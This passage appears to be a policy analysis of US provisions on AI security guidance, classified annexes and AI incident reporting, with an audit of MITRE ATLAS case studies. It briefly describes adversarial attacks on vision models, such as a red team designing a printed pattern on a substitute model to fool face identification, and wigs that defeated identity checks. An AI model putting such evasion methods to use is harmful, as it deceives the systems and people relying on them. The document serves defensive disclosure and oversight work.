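Section 411 of the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), as reported by the House Intelligence Committee in November 2025, would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook". The playbook could put detailed methods and intelligence assessments in a classified annex, and its unclassified portion would give companies general guidelines. The NSA would have had a year to submit its final report on the playbook, including a public version.

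The playbook covered the theft of advanced AI that would pose a grave national security threat if a foreign state acquired it, and strategies to stop attackers from copying the models or the ideas behind them. The invented case involved a painted decoy, not theft, so it would not have belonged in the annex.

Congress enacted a different text on 18 December 2025, which AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025). The provision refers to "security guidance" and does not mention a playbook or an annex. It requires the NSA director to publish the guidance and lets the director share it "at unclassified or classified levels". The NSA could still add a secret supplement to the public guidance, but the law does not require one and sets no deadline for publication.

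The enacted section is wider in one respect, because it includes sabotage. The NSA must identify parts of the AI supply chain or life cycle where access would let an adversary damage a system's integrity. Poisoned training data fits that wording well, but the painted decoys still fit badly because the opponent needed access only to a field.

The table separates enacted provisions from proposals.

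| Provision | Secret part | Status |
|---|---|---|
| House AI Security Playbook, section 411, fiscal year 2026 | Optional classified annex | Not enacted in this form |
| NSA security guidance, section 6601, fiscal year 2026 | No annex named; classified sharing allowed | Enacted |
| Intelligence spending, section 6102, fiscal year 2026 | Classified schedule | Enacted |
| Pentagon AI incident programme, section 1501 of H.R. 8800, fiscal year 2027 | Optional classified annex to an annual report | Proposed |
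| Senate intelligence bill S. 4615, fiscal year 2027 | Classified schedule; separate annex to the committee's report | Proposed |

The spending schedule is the clearest example of a secret supplement with legal force. Section 6102 of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) incorporates the schedule into the law, and the Senate Intelligence Committee confirms in its statement that the schedule "has the status of law". For 2027, the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* gives the total request for the National Intelligence Program, $81.9 billion, but leaves nearly all the details in its classified annex. A catalog could likewise publish the number of secret cases it holds, if the total were large enough to conceal any single case.

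Other enacted provisions could support a classified annex, though they don't create one. Section 1512 of the 2026 defence law requires a Pentagon-wide policy on AI security and a report by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. Section 1513 requires security standards for AI, which will become conditions of the relevant procurement contracts, according to Lawfare. Officials could use those contracts to require engineers with security clearances and tests against secret cases.

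The 2027 proposal fits the invented case much better than the playbook does. The committee print in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a central Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Incidents would include cases where an AI system "materially degrades mission performance or reliability" in real or realistic conditions. The crew could therefore report the decoys before anyone had proved there was an attack. Contractors and subcontractors could report too, with protection against retaliation.

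The programme would have to use these reports to inform testing. Its annual report to Congress would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex, and the public part would give the number of reports and the main trends. Testers would not automatically receive an annex written for congressional committees, so the annual report would help them only if the programme also sent them the cases.

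That print dates from May 2026, and later amendments may have changed it. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on its own version. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's. There is no sign that the NDAA has become law since.

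Enacting the programme would not guarantee that it worked. An earlier law required the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense to set up a group to share lessons from the war in Ukraine. The Senate Intelligence Committee complained in its statement that the two officials had not set up the group and that the intelligence agencies had not answered repeated inquiries.

### Annexes compared with publication

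An annex is better than publication when the exact details matter, the vulnerable system is still in use and officials can name the people who need to know. The drone meets these conditions because one manufacturer trains its detector, one agency runs the operational tests, and the opponent doesn't know how often its decoys work. If the manufacturer's engineers can read the annex, they can begin work on version 4 without giving the opponent a reason to paint more decoys.

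Publication is better when the same weakness affects many products and nobody has a complete list of their makers, because officials can't use an annex to warn a company they don't know about. Mistakes in an annex are also less likely to be corrected, since only a few cleared readers see it, whereas hundreds of outside researchers might try to reproduce a public result. Those readers could go on using a mistaken Secret entry for years. In the invented case, the mistake might be assuming that the paint exploits software when it would also fool people.

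The two methods can work together, but officials may stop writing public entries once they have an annex to put everything in. The drone programme could prevent this by requiring a general public entry, or a written reason for withholding one, whenever it adds a secret supplement.

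## Checking whether secrecy explains the gaps in a catalog

A tester who cannot read a classified annex sees only the public catalog, ATLAS, which describes no attack on a military AI system. Such attacks may be secret, but the gap has other possible explanations. Crews may have missed the attacks, or noticed them without recording them. Analysts may have filed them as ordinary deception or as electronic warfare (the jamming and faking of signals). The catalog may not collect such cases, or there may have been no attacks to report.

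### What ATLAS contains

Version 2026.07 of MITRE's ATLAS data has 68 case studies, and its newest entries date from 31 July 2026. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the catalog monthly, so later versions may have more.

The table counts each numbered case study once and keeps MITRE's division into incidents and exercises. Exercises are attacks that researchers or red teams carried out. The table counts a case as having a military victim only if the AI system under attack belonged to an armed force or defence body.

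| Case studies | Incidents | Exercises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18 | 50 | 68 |
| Target in the defence sector | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Military AI system as the victim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Physical object shown to a camera | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fake images or video in place of a real camera picture | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Military decoy, or false radar or navigation signal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The defence case is LAMEHUG, malware that Ukrainian authorities reported in July 2025. ATLAS attributes it to APT28, a group backed by the Russian state. The malware spread by phishing emails and used a language model to write its commands, but no Ukrainian AI system failed.

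In the only incident involving a physical object, a man wore wigs in selfies that matched the photographs on his forged driving licences. He passed the automated identity checks of the company ID.me, filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and collected at least $3.4 million.

The case most similar to the invented decoys is an exercise by MITRE's own red team. The team trained a substitute model on public data, used it to design a visual pattern, printed the pattern and placed it in front of a commercial face identification service. The service identified the wrong person, as intended. The drone's testers can use the method, but they can't learn from this case which patterns work on vehicles seen from above.

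MITRE uses the label "incident" broadly. One of the 18 is a security researcher's discovery that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had left its code exposed. Others involve stolen passwords or malicious software packages. In only five did an attacker clearly make a learned model misjudge its input or learn something false: the tax office fraud, the wigs, poisoned ransomware samples, Microsoft's Tay chatbot, and altered logos on phishing sites. A sixth, a deepfake tool on sale to criminals, probably did the same. So ATLAS documents very few real attacks like the invented one, even among civilian cases, where classification is rarely an obstacle.

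### Evidence for each explanation

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Secret | Classified files hold confirmed attacks on AI that match no public case |
| Unnoticed | Crews miss decoys that their own side has planted; old footage contains wrong labels that nobody questioned |
| Unrecorded | Crews describe attacks in interviews, or engineers retrained a model, but no report exists |
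| Filed as something else | Reports of decoys, jamming or software faults turn out, on a second reading, to involve a learned model |
| Outside the catalog's scope | Similar attacks that are already public are missing too |
| Non-existent | Crews reliably catch planted decoys, and a careful search of old footage finds no real ones |

Anyone can check the explanation about scope without secret files. Researchers have published attacks on stop signs and a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from detectors, and a US official has publicly discussed the tyres on aircraft wings. None of these is among the 68 case studies in ATLAS, and no case study concerns a car, an aircraft or a satellite picture. Secrecy cannot explain why the catalog lacks attacks that anyone can read about, so at least part of the gap must come from how it gathers its cases.

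MITRE (2024)'s description of its case studies does not exclude painted decoys, but the catalog depends on what people contribute. It names a reporter for 17 of the 18 incidents. Sixteen of those reporters are companies or software projects, and the other is a government body, Ukraine's computer emergency team, which reported LAMEHUG. Contributors have also shifted their attention to generative AI. Of the 35 case studies MITRE has added since the end of September 2025, 31 concern language models, AI agents or other generative services. The other four cover two deepfake attacks on face checks, the copying of models out of Google Photos, and the reuse of deleted account names to spread malicious models.

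Some cases missing from ATLAS may be in another catalog, where an audit of ATLAS alone would miss them. For example, the October 2026 release of MITRE's ATT&CK added techniques that focus on AI or that AI makes possible, and a campaign in which attackers used AI to breach Mexican government systems. A fake radar echo that fooled a learned classifier might be in neither catalog, because an air force would naturally report it to its electronic warfare specialists.

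An attack can pass unnoticed until someone looks for it. Norton's researchers found the altered logos by searching the logs of a commercial system that detects phishing websites. The attackers had changed the brand logos by hand, and this fooled the model that looked for imitations of known brands, although other parts of the system still caught the sites. A military could search its stored drone footage in the same way, and until one does, a lack of reports is poor evidence that no attacks happened.

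There is a reasonable case that the attacks missing from the catalog never happened, rather than that they were kept secret. An opponent gains nothing from studying a detector if a plywood launcher already draws missiles, and Russia's foam decoy drones don't require such study either. But this argument applies only to deliberate attacks on AI, not to camouflage that fools a model by accident.

Secrecy could plausibly explain some of the gaps, because US rules give officials good grounds to classify a failure rate like "18 of 24". But the rules are not evidence that officials have any such case to hide.

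### An invented calculation

Suppose, using invented figures, that two forces each face 200 attacks on their AI systems. In both, crews record half of the attacks they notice, and analysts recognise 40 per cent of those records as attacks on AI. The secretive force notices 30 per cent of the attacks but releases only 10 per cent of the cases its analysts identify. The inattentive force notices only 3 per cent but releases every case its analysts identify.

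| Step | Secretive force | Inattentive force |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 200 | 200 |
| Noticed | 60 | 6 |
| Recorded | 30 | 3 |
| Identified as attacks on AI | 12 | 1.2 |
| Released | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Each force would have an average of 1.2 public entries, so a reader could not tell from the catalog which was secretive and which was inattentive. But the two forces need different remedies. Ending secrecy would raise the secretive force's average to 12 but leave the inattentive force's at 1.2. The inattentive force would reach 12 if it noticed as many attacks as the secretive force, with no change to its classification rules.

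A public count of zero is also compatible with hundreds of attacks. If each of the secretive force's 200 attacks independently had the same 0.6 per cent chance of becoming public, there would be about a 30 per cent chance that none did. With 500 attacks, the chance would still be about 5 per cent.

The calculation treats the steps as separate, but secrecy can also affect the earlier ones. Crews can be less likely to notice an attack because they have never read about a similar one, and secrecy can keep a report from the engineer who would have recognised a weakness in the model. Ending secrecy might therefore raise the earlier percentages too, and the inattentive force could gain something. However, the secretive force's low release rate may not be entirely due to classification, because a case can also go unreleased when nobody has time to write a public version.

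### What experts say about the barriers

In July 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and a Stanford programme held a workshop on weaknesses in AI systems, with participants from industry, universities, law and government. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reported their conclusions, describing problems at nearly every step of the calculation.

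Detecting some attacks requires knowledge of machine learning that many security teams lack. Organisations may also have little incentive to look for attacks or disclose them. People disagree about what counts as an attack. For example, someone wearing sunglasses may be trying to defeat facial recognition or may just be blocking the sun. Those who identified a weakness or an attack rarely told anyone else. Participants from industry and government said they would benefit from regular exchanges, but that there was no network for such exchanges and that "bureaucratic, policy, and cultural barriers" stood in the way.

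Classification could be one of those policy barriers, but the workshop's account does not depend on it. Most of the discussion concerned companies, which can stay silent without any secrecy law. Musser and colleagues expected the problem to go mostly unnoticed until long after attackers had succeeded. Many participants also did not want every vulnerability published.

The workshop found no specialised, trusted forum for sharing incidents, but MITRE has since opened one. Newer work suggests that a forum has not been enough. *FLARE-AI* (2026) finds little evidence that AI developers publish reports of flaws or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Researchers often have to fill in several overlapping forms to tell everyone concerned, which probably discourages reporting. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications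 Law and Policy* (2025) attributes significant under-reporting in public incident databases to voluntary reporting.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a field-wide agenda, draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts. They ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among their priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness. A failure that one organisation discovers often stays unknown to others until it happens again. *AI Security Priorities* argues that people now know about this problem, and that the main obstacle is a lack of institutions and technical systems for sharing.

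The agenda gives secrecy a more definite role than the 2022 workshop did. Private AI laboratories face foreign state spies but have limited access to classified intelligence about them, and the agenda recommends that government share more of it. It also proposes removing identifying details, combining reports, and giving different groups different levels of access. Because the agenda is about leading AI companies rather than armed forces, it is only indirect evidence about drone crews. Some of its authors work for or own companies that would profit from its advice on red-teaming and auditing. Its disclosure does not list incident sharing among the recommendations that match those companies' services, which makes this part easier to trust.

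Both groups of experts identified barriers that would leave gaps in a catalog even if nothing were classified. Neither group measured how many cases each barrier keeps out.

### Checks that would not expose the cases

Each year, a government could publish how many suspected attacks on AI its forces recorded, how many of those its analysts identified as attacks, and how many it released. In the invented calculation, the secretive force would report 12 identified cases and the inattentive force about one. The reporting programme in the House's 2027 defence bill comes close to this proposal.

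Testers would learn more from totals divided by technique, using the public ATLAS technique numbers. But a small count can reveal which attack it refers to. If the air force reported one evasion attack on one aerial detector that summer, the opponent would recognise its own decoys. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes this trade-off in AI incident reports, where categories have to be fine enough to separate different kinds of incident, but a rare combination of categories can identify a single case. Publishers can hide counts below a threshold or add random noise to them, and rare combinations may then disappear from the published figures.

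Suppose the 12 cases fall under four techniques, with five, four, two and one in each, and officials hide every count below five. Readers would see only the count for the largest technique. It would be better for officials to publish the total every year and the breakdown by technique every five years, when most counts would have grown large enough to show.

The accuracy of the totals depends on the reports behind them. Aviation is an encouraging precedent, because the European Union combines compulsory and voluntary reporting of safety incidents with protection from punishment and the mandatory removal of identifying details. A military scheme could also require less in the initial report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that the European Commission asks only for a likely cause in the initial report and for the definite cause in the final one.

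Auditors with clearances could compare the secret and public lists. They would take a random sample of secret reports that have no public counterpart and record the reason for each: an official had classified it, nobody had written a public version, the catalog's maintainers had not accepted it, or the analyst had filed it as something else. They could publish the share in each group without describing any case. Inspectors general already review samples of classified documents for marking errors, so they would know the method, but they would need help from people who understand machine learning.

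Auditors should sample reports of decoys, electronic warfare and software faults as well as files labelled as attacks on AI. In the secretive force, 18 of the 30 recorded attacks are filed under other labels, so auditors who opened only the AI files would miss them.

Totals and audits of reports miss attacks that nobody noticed. To estimate how many there were, two teams could separately search the same stored footage. If one team found 20 suspicious failures, the other found 15, and 10 were on both lists, a standard estimate of the total would be 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. Together the teams found 25, so they probably missed about five. The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to find. Some decoys are hard for anyone to see, so the true number would probably be higher. The teams could publish only whether unnoticed failures outnumbered recorded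 ones and keep the other results secret.

The delay before release would also help show whether secrecy is holding back military cases. MITRE's data include the date of each attack and the date its entry was created. For the eight incidents added since the end of September 2025, the gap ranges from five weeks to 19 months, with a median of about six and a half months. Secrecy would be adding little delay if military cases took about as long, but it would be the obvious explanation if they appeared only after 10 years, when the standard term of classification ends.

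These dates are rough. Some give only the month of the attack. The entry on a compromised version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a creation date ten months before the attack. The entry on ShadowRay, an attack on computers that run AI workloads, is dated March 2025, although MITRE had announced the case in September 2024.

An average delay would also leave out every case that is still secret, so it would make release look faster than it is. Auditors should instead follow all the cases from a given year and report what share had become public after one, five and ten years. If the share for the secretive force's 12 cases stayed at 10 per cent for a decade, that would suggest secrecy or neglect, and the auditors' recorded reasons would show which.
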